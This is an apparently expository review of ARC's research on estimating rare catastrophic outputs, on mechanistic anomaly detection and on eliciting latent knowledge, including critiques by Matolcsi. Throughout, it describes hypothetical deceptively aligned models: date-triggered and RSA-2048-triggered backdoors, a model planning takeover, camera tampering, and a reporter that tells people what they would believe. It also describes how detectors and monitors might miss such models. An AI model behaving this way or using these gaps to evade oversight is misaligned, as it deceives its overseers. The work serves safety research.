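Suppose a catastrophic output has probability p = 10⁻⁹ per run. N random runs will produce Np catastrophes on average, and an estimate of p from their observed frequency will typically be off by a fraction of about 1/√(Np). Estimating p to within about 10% therefore requires about 100 catastrophes, which takes about 10¹¹ runs. If developers see no catastrophes in a billion runs, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 3 in a billion, so the true value could be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻³⁰.

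Such small probabilities matter partly because of scale. At p = 10⁻⁹, a chatbot that answers a billion queries a day would cause about one catastrophe a day. Small probabilities also matter because a model's inputs change over time. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that checks with every input whether the year 2032 has arrived. Until then it does exactly what its developers want, and afterwards it does something completely different. It would almost never misbehave on today's inputs, because hardly any would indicate that 2032 had arrived, but it would misbehave on almost every input once 2032 came.

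### Training against the estimate

In ordinary adversarial training, a red team looks for inputs that make the model misbehave, and developers train the model until it no longer misbehaves on them. To test the 2032 model, the red team could change the dates on newspaper articles. But a capable model might notice that other details, such as the president's name, didn't fit and conclude that it was being tested.

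The red team has an easier job under ARC's training scheme because it only has to find a distribution on which the model has some chance of misbehaving, not an input that triggers the misbehaviour. It could replace the president's name with a random one and randomise every other detail it can't predict. Some documents in this distribution should be convincing, even if none of the ones the red team tries are.

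Hilton imagines that the model has three neurons, each of which checks one such detail, and that it misbehaves if all three fire at once. An estimator could find this structure from the weights without identifying what would make any of the neurons fire. Ideally, training the model to lower the estimated probability would then remove the dangerous branch.

An estimate made by multiplying sampled frequencies can be rough. In ARC's earlier example, a catastrophe requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. In the million runs that ARC allows for each condition, the condition occurs once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it never occurs. There is a 75% chance that at least one of the three never occurs, which makes the estimated probability of catastrophe 0.

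With 100 million runs per condition, each of the three estimates would typically be off by 10%, and their product by about 17%. That takes 300 million runs in total. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs for the same accuracy.

Wrongly assuming independence would distort the estimate far more than having too few runs. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. Errors in the individual probabilities also multiply as the number of conditions grows. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, 20 features must all be active, each with a probability of 1/100, so the combined probability is 10⁻⁴⁰ if they are independent. If each probability were really 1/50, the combined probability would be about a million times larger.

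ARC argues that it can tolerate large errors in these estimates. Catastrophic plans are complicated, so a benign model is extremely unlikely to carry one out by accident. A deceptively aligned model would do so deliberately whenever it mistakenly concluded that it was no longer being tested, so its probability of catastrophe should be much higher than a benign model's, even if both are tiny. To tell them apart, an estimator would only have to detect that the model might choose to cause a catastrophe under some conditions.

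This seems a good reason to accept rough estimates when comparing two finished models. Training requires more accurate estimates because it keeps lowering the estimated probability. Once training has removed the most likely triggers, the remaining ones may contribute less to the estimate than the estimator's errors do.

ARC's post also outlines ways to estimate these probabilities by modelling the activity of each layer in turn. One method models each layer as a normal distribution. Another models it as a sum of features that become active independently, and chooses the features by how well they account for the layer's activity on average. But a feature that matters for catastrophes, such as the post's example of "lethality", may be almost useless for describing typical behaviour. The post lists finding a better criterion as a major open question.

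### The first test on language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several estimation methods on small trained transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, with 1, 2 or 4 layers. A "catastrophe" meant that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) was a particular target, such as "tree".

The researchers used eight input distributions, each of which chose the tokens of a prompt independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts from each distribution. They tested the methods on targets with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was limited to about as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually give an estimate of 0.

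Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs "tree" only after one particular prompt, which has a probability of 10⁻⁶. If we use that prompt half the time instead, it becomes 500,000 times more common, so we count each "tree" as 1/500,000 of a hit. The average count per run is still 10⁻⁶, and we need only a few runs to estimate it.

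It is hard to know which prompts to favour. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which show roughly how changing each token would affect the target's score. Their simpler method made promising tokens more likely at each position. Their other method started from a random prompt and repeatedly replaced tokens, favouring changes that would raise the target's score.

The remaining methods used activation extrapolation, which runs the model on ordinary prompts, records the activity in the last hidden layer, and extrapolates to activity that would produce the target. It does not search for a triggering prompt. A simple version fits a normal distribution to the recorded activity, but in the experiments this described the extremes badly, and quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) did better.

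1. Record the last hidden layer's activations on n ordinary prompts, and rescale them so that their components are uncorrelated.
2. Split each set of activations into a part a, which lies along a single direction chosen for the target, and a remainder b.
3. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² artificial sets of activations.
4. Count how many of the combinations make the target the top choice. Sorting the values of a makes it unnecessary to check every pair.

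Suppose the target wins only if a and b both have unusual values, each of which occurs on one prompt in 10,000. If a and b are independent, the target's probability is 10⁻⁸, and a sample of 65,536 prompts will almost certainly not include one where it wins. But six or seven of the prompts should have the unusual a, and another six or seven the unusual b. Pairing every prompt's a with every prompt's b gives 4.3 billion combinations, and the target should win in about 43 of them, which matches the true probability of 10⁻⁸.

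QLD was the method closest to ARC's theory, because it assumes a and b are independent. Rescaling ensures only that they are uncorrelated. If extreme values of one make extreme values of the other more or less likely, the estimate will be wrong.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. The loss is 0 when the estimate is correct. It is 6.7 if the estimate is ten times too low and 1.4 if it is ten times too high, so it penalises underestimates more heavily.

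Both importance-sampling methods scored better than QLD, which beat ordinary sampling and the simple normal fit. In the talk, Hilton pointed out that the results also varied greatly between input distributions, some of which may be harder.

Matolcsi regards this as a negative result for ARC, because the method inspired by its ideas did worse than the baseline. He accepts that first experiments can't settle the matter, but he objects to counting the paper as evidence in ARC's favour. Hilton, of ARC, agrees that black-box methods, which search for inputs without analysing how the model works, currently perform better. He still has theoretical reasons to expect methods that use the model's internals to outperform them eventually, and ARC has gone back to simpler networks to look for such methods.

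QLD was a narrow test of ARC's theory because it used only the last hidden layer, while ARC hopes to use the structure of all the layers. It also extrapolated from random samples, so it was not mechanistic in ARC's sense. The fact that QLD was outperformed shows that one simple use of independence is not enough. But nobody has shown that a better method works on trained transformers, and ARC's later success at estimating small probabilities was on random networks.

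### A different way to score the methods

The ranking of the methods also depends on how their estimates are scored. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is 0, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to targets whose true probabilities they knew. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions without the adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at 0.

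Importance sampling often produced no triggering prompt for the rarest targets, so its estimate was 0. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest targets.

Parulekar and Liu also tested their own method, which treats a very rare event as a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁸ is the product of eight probabilities of 1/10. The method generates many possible activations for the last layer and keeps those that come closest to giving the target the highest score. It copies these, varies the copies at random and selects again, until the target scores highest. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round.

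On a loss that penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the 1-layer and 4-layer models, and tied with QLD on the 2-layer model. On losses that penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than this method because QLD's overestimates avoided the largest penalties.

These results make it harder to conclude that searching for inputs works better than studying activations, but they don't show that ARC's approach works. The new method also relies on sampling, and some of the activations it generates may not correspond to any real text. The reference values are uncertain too. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a typical error of 48%.

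### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi doubts that such estimates would be useful even if researchers found better methods. He distinguishes between predicting how often a model will fail in use and treating the estimate only as a quantity to minimize during training.

For prediction, he imagines a model that behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts and the three are independent, they should occur together in about 8 of every trillion prompts. But unkind prompts may also be more likely to be untrue, which would make this estimate far too low. That correlation would come from how people write prompts, so even a complete analysis of the model might not reveal it.

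ARC answers that it needs to know about such correlations only if the model has learned them, in which case the model's weights should represent them. Matolcsi finds this position reasonable but thinks it gives up most of the practical value. A model probably hasn't learned how often users will happen to provoke it into strange behaviour.

For training, the red team has to describe a distribution of realistic-looking inputs, at least a few of which would trigger the model. Matolcsi expects this to be very hard, especially if nobody can name a single input that would trigger it. The estimate also has to stay reliable while the model is being trained to lower it. Otherwise training may produce a model that is just as dangerous but gets a lower estimate.

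His most extreme case, which comes from Christiano, is a model that behaves well until someone shows it the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model can easily check proposed factors by multiplying them. Developers who don't know the factors can put them in a distribution only by chance, and a random guess at one of the 1,024-bit primes has about a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being right. Removing this trigger would lower even a perfect estimate by only about that much. Any realistic estimator's errors would be vastly larger, so training would get no usable signal to remove it.

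Hilton suggests that specifying a distribution indirectly might get around this. His example uses a hash function, for which nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. A red team could still specify the distribution of inputs whose hash begins with 40 zeros. A trigger of this kind has a probability of about one in a trillion on ordinary inputs, but it is certain to occur on the specified distribution.

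The red team could likewise specify inputs that contain the correct factors of RSA-2048, but someone would have to think of that trigger first. The estimator would also have to work from the description alone, since nobody could produce a sample input. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need more sophisticated versions of low probability estimation, but he knows of no proposed solution.

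Matolcsi is most worried that good estimates may be impossible. Suppose we give ChatGPT ten random words from a dictionary and want to estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends by saying that it wants to kill the user. The conversation could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he does not see how anyone could add up their probabilities.

ARC usually replies that it needs to know only as much as the model does, but Matolcsi finds this standard unclear. The only reading he can make sense of is that a scheming model may have its own estimate of how likely its signal to act is to appear, which ARC could try to extract. But extracting a belief that the model wants to hide is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and it is unclear why tracking probabilities through a distribution of inputs would help with that.

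Responding to Matolcsi's wider critique, Hilton largely agreed that the programme is dauntingly ambitious, but he still thought the target was promising. He wanted ARC's top priority to be identifying and testing concrete points of disagreement. The RSA-2048 example is a strong objection to any claim that low probability estimation could eliminate every trigger, but a weaker one to using the method on triggers like Hilton's three neurons, where a red team can plausibly make each part of the trigger fairly common.

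### Forecasting from ordinary queries

Developers can also forecast rare failures without knowing anything about a model's internal structure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the elicitation probability of each query in an ordinary test set, which is the chance that the model's reply shows a given bad behaviour. Even the most dangerous query in the set can have an elicitation probability far below 1, so a test that samples one reply per query may miss the behaviour.

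Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities tend to follow a regular pattern as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, −log Q(n) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n becomes ten times larger. For example, if Q is 10⁻⁶ for n = 100 and 10⁻³ for n = 1,000, the exponent has halved. If the pattern continues, Q will be 10^−1.5, or about 3%, for n = 10,000, and 10^−0.75, or about 18%, for n = 100,000. They estimate the trend by fitting a straight line to transformed values of the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

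They tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, with queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries. They also forecast how likely some system prompts (developers' standing instructions to a model) were to make a model choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

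This method is much closer to practical use than anything ARC has produced, since it works on large commercial models and realistic misuse. But it assumes that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the experiments extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. The method would fail on the 2032 model. If none of the test queries came close to convincing that model that 2032 had arrived, their elicitation probabilities would contain no sign of what the model would do once it was convinced.

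Importance sampling can also be applied to the replies instead of the queries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create unsafe versions of a model that give harmful replies much more often. They sample replies from these versions, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. This estimates how often the original would respond harmfully to a particular query, using far fewer samples than asking it repeatedly would take. Developers still have to choose the query, so a date-based trigger would escape this method too unless they included a query that convinced the model the date had come.

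## Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks, when an input arrives, whether the model is handling it in the usual way, whereas low probability estimation is meant to establish in advance whether a model could misbehave. Waiting for the input could help with triggers that nobody can guess. For example, developers can't write down the prime factors of RSA-2048 to test whether they trigger misbehaviour, but if someone gives them to the model, the detector receives them too. In ARC's late-2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano expects that recognising a trigger when it appears is radically easier than working out from the model alone that a trigger exists.

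A factory can measure its widgets and hold back any that are far from the average, without knowing what a bad widget looks like, as Mark Xu explained to Filan (2023). Measuring a model's outputs this way would not reveal sensor tampering, because the footage looks normal. ARC therefore wants to check whether the reasoning that produced the output is unusual.

### The procedure

1. Developers collect a trusted dataset D, a large set of inputs on which they are confident that the model M does what they want. M's loss, a number that is high when an output looks bad, is low on D.
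2. An algorithm finds an explanation π for the low loss. Given π, the estimator G should predict a low average loss on D.
3. A new input x* arrives, and M's output looks good.
4. G uses the same π to estimate the loss on x* alone.
5. If this estimate is also low, π accounts for the good result. If it is high, the output looks good for some reason that π leaves out, and the detector flags it.

People can then examine the flagged output, block it, or shut M down and retrain it on that input.

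In step 4, G must not simply run M on x*, because that would give a low loss whatever the reason for M's output. Christiano and colleagues do not require G to run M. In their description, G must return 2 when asked for 2 but need not return 4 when asked for 2 × 2, because it reflects only the calculations described in its arguments.

A toy network shows how the test works. Suppose the network predicts whether a vault's camera will show a diamond. The input d is 1 if the diamond is in the vault, and the input t is 1 if someone has put a photograph of it in front of the lens. There are two hidden neurons,

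h₁ = ReLU(d − t) and h₂ = ReLU(t),

and the prediction is h₁ + h₂. Nobody tampers with the camera in the trusted data, so h₂ is always 0 there. π can then consist of a single fact, that the prediction equals h₁.

| Case | d | t | h₁ | h₂ | Prediction | Estimate from π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted data, diamond in place | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trusted data, vault empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
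| New input, diamond gone, photograph in front of the lens | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New input, diamond in place, photograph in front of the lens | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network is right about the camera in all four cases, so its squared error is always 0. G uses π to estimate an error of 0 for the first two cases and 1 for the last two, which the detector flags. The diamond is safe in the last case, but the camera shows it for an unusual reason, and the method is meant to detect only that.

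A trained network has no neuron labelled "photograph", so π would have to pick out the usual route without labels. Christiano suggests practising on language models that can reach the same answer in two ways. If someone asks whether at least one of two statements is true, a model may answer yes because it classifies the first as true or because it classifies the second as true. If every yes in the trusted data came from the first statement, a good method should flag a yes that comes from the second.

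### Why unusual activations are not enough

An ordinary outlier detector would also have caught the photograph, because h₂ had never been active before. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's work, Neyman (2023) gives two reasons such detectors may fail on real networks.

A simple outlier detector treats all directions in a network's activity as equally important. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent, normally distributed activations, and the detector adds up their squared distances from the average, measured in standard deviations. The total is normally about 1,000, give or take 45. If the one activation that determines whether the model behaves well is five standard deviations from its average, it adds only about 25, which the detector can't distinguish from ordinary variation. But if 200 activations that have no effect on the output each shift by one standard deviation, the total rises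 by about 200 and sets off an alarm.

The second reason is that the important feature may not be a linear function of the activations. Neyman's example is the product of three activations. Suppose each activation is either 1 or −1, and their product is always 1 in the trusted data. If the four possible combinations, (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), are equally common, each activation averages 0 and no two are correlated. A new input that gives (−1, −1, −1) is exactly as far from the average as the other four, so a detector that uses only averages and correlations would not flag it. A detector that tracked the product would, because the product has changed from 1 to −1.

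There are far too many possible products to track. Neyman hopes that π will identify the features that actually cause the model to do well on D, so that the detector can look for outliers among those. He grants that plain outlier detection might work reasonably well when the difference is linear. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* also reports that detectors built without ARC's theory separate normal from abnormal inputs well on some tasks.

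Another alternative is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for instance to tell lies from true statements. *MAD Agenda*, another set of informal notes by awestover, points out that training one requires labelled examples of both kinds, and nobody has examples of a betrayal that hasn't happened yet.

### What the method takes for granted

The trusted data may have more than one good explanation. In the toy network, an explanation describing both neurons would predict the camera just as well and would also cover the photograph. A detector using this explanation would never flag anything. The method therefore needs to consider every small explanation that fits the trusted data well enough, and flag the new input if any of them fails on it.

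This depends on the philosophical claim that if every small argument that explains the model's behaviour on the trusted data also covers the new input, then nothing relevant has changed, and the model doesn't "know" that anything unusual is going on. *MAD Agenda* says it relies quite heavily on a similar assumption, that simple explanations don't account for bad behaviour. Penalising length favours simple explanations, and in the toy network it would remove h₂. But the notes point out that a simpler explanation may describe the model less well, and it isn't clear how to balance simplicity against accuracy.

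The claim might be true by definition if "know" just means that some argument distinguishes the two cases. ARC responds that people can look for counterexamples without defining "know". A clear counterexample would be a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors even though no heuristic argument distinguishes this from its normal behaviour.

The steps of the procedure have very different standing.

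| What has to be true | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The trusted dataset contains no misbehaviour | Careful data collection; no conjecture |
| A suitable π exists | A version of the no-coincidence conjecture for trained networks |
| An algorithm can find π | "Train and explain" |
| G can use π to predict the average loss on D | The matching sampling principle, plus a way to handle real data |
| G can apply π to a single input | Nothing formal |
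| An input that π covers is safe, and most that it doesn't cover are not | The philosophical claim; nothing formal |

Even a proof of the matching sampling principle would not help with single inputs. Running the network once on x* gives its exact loss, which is as accurate and as fast as the principle could require. ARC's conjectures concern estimates that are always accurate, but anomaly detection needs an estimate that is wrong when the model does well for a new reason.

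ARC often works on an easier problem, safe distillation, in which "anomaly" has a clear definition. Developers have a slow model T that they trust and a fast model U that they don't, and they train U to give the same answers as T. An anomaly is any input on which the two disagree, and the aim is to detect anomalies without running T, in about the time it takes to run U. Matolcsi doubts that this makes the task much easier. If T plays chess by searching every possible continuation and U is a neural network, the two may often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching U's activations to parts of T's search.

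### A schemer's usual reason

Matolcsi also questions whether the method would catch a deceptively aligned model. Such a model behaves well in training to gain power in the long run and later betrays its users for the same reason, so in one sense its reasoning has not changed.

Filan put a similar case to Xu, in which a model checks the date every day and plans to behave well until day 50, then take over. Training ends on day 40. Xu answered that any explanation of why the model never harmed anyone in training has to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the check gives a different result, so the explanation no longer holds. The detector can flag this without knowing what the model will do next.

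Whether this answers Matolcsi depends on how π represents the model's decision to behave well. To predict a low loss, π must combine "it does what gains it power" with the fact that good behaviour gains the model power on the trusted inputs. If π treats that fact as fixed, π fails on day 50, as Xu wants. But π might instead reproduce the model's reasoning for each input. G would then predict the betrayal correctly, and the estimated loss would be high if the result looked bad. If the model also planned to tamper with the cameras, the estimated loss would be low and the detector would not flag the output.

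Filan worried about such broad explanations too. He wanted a model that learns a new board game to count as doing the same kind of thing as before, but a definition loose enough for that might also include a model that has always been waiting to take over. Matolcsi does not see why there should be a definition that includes the model learning the game and excludes the one waiting to take over.

### Harmless surprises

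Xu's rule flags anything that was constant in training and then changes. A detector that follows it will catch Hilton's model that waits for the year 2032, but it will also flag a harmless model that has never seen a date in 2032.

Xu thinks this is manageable as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted data. Developers can list every mechanism that occurred in the trusted data, flag any others, and add those that turn out to be harmless to the list. With a million trusted inputs, he expects a false alarm rate on the order of one in a million.

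That seems right for any single rare mechanism, but rare mechanisms can add up. By a standard statistical estimate, the share of new inputs that use an unseen mechanism is about the same as the share of trusted inputs that use a mechanism seen only once. If 10,000 of the million trusted inputs each used a mechanism that no other trusted input did, about 1% of new inputs would set off an alarm. For a chatbot that gets a billion queries a day, that is about 10 million daily alarms. The alarm rate therefore depends on how finely the method distinguishes mechanisms, which nobody has defined.

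Xu hopes that the divisions will be broad. A model that has learned to add should not be flagged for adding larger numbers than it has ever seen, because it uses the same algorithm. But sometimes people want a model to do something quite new. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and an AI that builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond stays in the vault, but it is hard to see how it could be there for the usual reason.

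Others at ARC agree that a detector that relies only on past examples would probably flag the nanobots. They expect such false alarms only in outlandish situations, but Matolcsi suspects that an unfamiliar type of drill would be enough to cause one. He adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful while there is no working algorithm.

Christiano raised this problem in the original post. If there were no robberies in the trusted data, a clever defence against a robber may look as suspicious as tampering, because both are new. He gives three reasons to continue anyway:

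- A model could still achieve superhuman results if developers blocked only some kinds of new mechanism.
- To prevent betrayals, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people look more closely. This fails if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if people can't judge the output after the detector has flagged it.
- Comparing several sensors might help to tell tampering from a new but honest way of protecting the diamond.

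### Small misdeeds in the trusted data

The procedure assumes that the model never misbehaves on the trusted data. A deceptively aligned model might already be doing small harmful things there that nobody has noticed. π would then include the mechanism behind them, and a larger betrayal through the same mechanism would seem normal.

Christiano answers by allowing for a small share ε of bad cases. Suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted data for four reasons. In 95% of cases nobody touches it, in 4.93% a guard moves it and puts it back, in 0.05% the guard drops it and picks it up, and in 0.02% someone tampers with the camera. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but are confident that bad ones account for less than ε = 0.1% of cases.

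A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 99.9% of the cases. Every such set must include the first two reasons, but it may leave out either or both of the others. The detector flags a new input if some plausibly good set fails to explain it. It therefore flags tampering, even though tampering occurred in the trusted data, and does not flag the guard moving the diamond. It also raises a false alarm when the guard drops the diamond.

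The real algorithm would apply this to parts of π instead of a list of separate reasons. Those parts have to work like the terms of a sum. If the algorithm could leave out any individual case, it could always leave out the new input, and the detector would flag everything.

A lower ε reduces false alarms, but ε has to stay above the true share of bad cases. If tampering made up 0.2% of the trusted data and the developers set ε to 0.1%, no plausibly good set could exclude all the tampering, and the detector would accept it. The method works for rare misdeeds whose mechanism is separate from the model's good behaviour, so it would fail on a model that did slight harm in most of its answers.

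In his interview with Filan, Xu asked how developers could know that their trusted data was clean. He suggested starting with an untrained model, whose random actions are too incoherent to hack every sensor. Developers could then check whether the diamond appears on camera for the same reason when the trained model is in charge. He called the matter complicated and said he did not quite know what was going on.

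### On hold

In 2022, ARC devoted about a third of its research to using explanations to detect anomalies, assuming it already had the explanations. In 2023, Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was that they would "just get nothing", though he thought that if the approach worked at all, it would probably work for both deceptive alignment and ELK.

By 2026, the work was mostly on hold. The hope still lacks a precise mathematical statement, and according to the Alignment Research Center's staff account, nobody has provided serious evidence for it. The account's author can't begin to explain how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many colleagues are still optimistic that it is possible. If it worked, the author expects it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model scores well in ways its developers didn't intend.

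The account lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a practical reason for the pause, saying that the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. In the comments, he says that ARC could get most of what it wants from an estimator that predicts whether a thorough investigation would find something horribly wrong. But this would miss a takeover that no investigation could reveal. To catch that, he says, ARC will eventually have to refer to the causes of what people observe, not only the observations.

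## Getting a model to report what it knows

An anomaly detector can warn people that the diamond appears on camera for an unusual reason, but it can't determine whether the diamond is safe. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) draws the same distinction between anomaly detection, which warns people not to trust an output, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which aims at a reliable answer. A warning may be enough to stop a deceptively aligned model, but ARC requires ELK to give the right answer even in situations unlike anything in the trusted data, such as a robbery with nanobots.

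### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, start with a predictor, a model that receives the first part of a video and a sequence of actions and predicts the rest of the video. They add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious approach is to train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault holding the diamond and people can follow everything it does, so they can label the answers with confidence. One then hopes that the reporter will also answer honestly when a stronger AI carries out plans that nobody can follow.

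To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of linked facts from which one can calculate how likely each fact is given the others. The predictor's net might record what is at every point in space. The person's might have one entry for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country". Two quite different reporters could then emerge from training:

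- The direct translator looks up the diamond's position in the predictor's net and converts it into the person's terms.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If a photograph hides the fact that a pedestal is empty, the direct translator answers that nothing is on it, while the human simulator answers that something is. But if people judge every training case correctly, the two give the same answers in training and have the same loss, so training on these labels can't favour the direct translator, which is the honest one.

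Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 20 wrong. A perfect human simulator would match all 10,000 labels, but a perfect direct translator would disagree with the 20 wrong ones. Extra cameras and more careful labellers would make such mistakes rarer, but the two reporters would still differ whenever the AI found a plan that misled people. Christiano and colleagues also think it is unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

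The same problem can arise with other ways of training. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns that a search for any mapping from the AI's Bayes net to the person's may find the human simulator, because the simulator also translates the observations correctly.

One entry in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two cases with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward if its answers depended on an irrelevant difference between the cases, such as the vault's temperature. Labels wouldn't fix this, since people can't label these cases.

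### Looking at what caused the answer

During 2022, ARC moved almost all of its ELK research to an approach that may work without an honest reporter. Suppose developers have only a human simulator, and they ask it whether the diamond is still in place. In the trusted data, it answers yes because the predictor expects the diamond to stay in place and therefore predicts footage of a diamond, which would convince a person. When someone tampers with the camera, the footage and the person's belief are the same, but the footage has a different cause. If a method could tell the two mechanisms apart, developers could accept a yes only when it was produced in the usual way.

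ARC expects this to raise false alarms when an AI protects the diamond in a new way. As a fix, ARC suggests using two sensors, the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and identifying "the diamond is safe" as the point where the causes of the two readings meet. If the AI fights off a robber for the first time, the cause of the readings is new, but it still affects both sensors by keeping the diamond safe. A robber who tampers with both sensors affects them without keeping the diamond safe.

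The detector would consider subsets of the explanation π. Each subset must account for nearly all of the agreement between camera and plate in the trusted data, and for each sensor's individual reading on the new input. If any such subset fails to account for the agreement between the sensors on the new input, the detector would flag the input.

Tampering fails this test because a selection can include the links from tampering to the camera and to the plate but leave out the link from tampering to the two sensors' agreement, which the trusted data hardly requires. A new defence passes because every selection must include two links that together account for the agreement. The trusted data requires the link from the diamond's safety to the sensors' agreement, and the new readings require the link from the defence to the diamond's safety.

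Even with two sensors, the method may pick out the wrong fact. The two readings can also be traced back to the fact that something that looks and weighs like the diamond is on the plate, which is still true if a robber leaves a convincing fake of the same weight. ARC points out that the real world offers a much richer set of relationships than two sensors do. It mostly put the idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

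### Safe distillation

Safe distillation, ARC's easier practice problem, doesn't require deciding what counts as normal, because the right answer is whatever the slow, trusted model T would output. The test has to evaluate the fast, untrusted model U without running T.

Christiano and colleagues outlined a method in their 2024 paper on heuristic estimators:

1. Find an explanation π for which G(E[‖U(x) − T(x)‖²] | π) is low. Such a π explains why the two models' outputs are close on the training inputs.
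2. Run U on a new input x* and keep its computational trace, the record of every intermediate value.
3. Calculate G(T(x*) | π, trace), an estimate of T's answer based on U's own work.
4. Compare the estimate with U's actual answer. If they differ, U may have departed from T.

For example, suppose T decides whether a number is divisible by 9 by subtracting 9 until less than 9 is left. For 7,254, that takes 806 subtractions. U instead adds the digits, gets 18, and checks whether 18 is divisible by 9. But U has a hidden rule, never triggered in training, that reverses its answer for numbers ending in 54, so it answers no. π contains the fact that 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number and the sum of its digits always leave the same remainder. G finds the 18 in U's trace and concludes that T would answer yes, without doing any subtraction.

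This works only if U does the honest calculation before giving a dishonest answer. If U skipped the sum whenever its hidden rule applied, the trace would not contain 18, and G could at best detect that nothing in the trace supported U's answer.

Matolcsi's chess objection is about step 1. He had pictured the method as matching circuits in U to the parts of T that play the same role, but there seem to be no such matches when U is a neural network and T searches every continuation to the end of the game.

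The divisibility example suggests a partial reply. Adding digits doesn't resemble repeated subtraction either, yet one fact about the number 10 connects them. The 2024 outline, which predates the objection, likewise requires only an explanation of why the outputs agree. For chess, π could contain facts about the game, such as that a player who wins a queen for nothing can usually force a win. If U's trace showed that U had found a way to win a queen but then played something else, G could estimate that T's output would differ from U's. But the link between winning a queen and the result of a perfect search is only statistical, and nobody has derived it from the rules of chess. The reply therefore weakens the objection in principle but doesn't make the method more practical.

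Matolcsi thinks realistic cases are about as hard. U might answer in a single pass through its network, while T writes out a long chain of reasoning. If the models can also search the web or consult people, no precise mathematical statement explains why they agree, because part of the explanation is what one finds on the web. He concludes that a trusted slow model helps very little, and that ARC would still have to detect anomalies from examples alone. That would set back more than a practice problem, since he believes most of ARC's theoretical work during his time there assumed a reliable slow model or catastrophe detector.

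### Removing part of the plan

In 2025, Matolcsi described another ARC idea for distinguishing tampering from a new kind of honest protection. It relies on tampering being fragile, in that incomplete tampering leaves the sensors with inconsistent readings.

Suppose a robber can enter the vault through a door or a window, and two cameras point at the diamond. An honest plan locks the door and bars the window. A tampering plan lets the robber take the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of each camera. The predictor forecasts what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only some of a plan's steps.

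| Steps carried out | Honest plan | Tampering plan |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both cameras show the diamond | Both cameras show the diamond |
| First only | Both show an empty pedestal | Camera 1 shows the diamond, camera 2 an empty pedestal |
| Second only | Both show an empty pedestal | Camera 1 shows an empty pedestal, camera 2 the diamond |
| Neither | Both show an empty pedestal | Both show an empty pedestal |

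Removing part of the honest plan can lose the diamond, but the cameras still agree with each other. If removing any part of a plan makes the cameras disagree, the AI was probably proposing to tamper with them. This test doesn't require the AI to protect the diamond in a familiar way, so the nanobot defence could pass.

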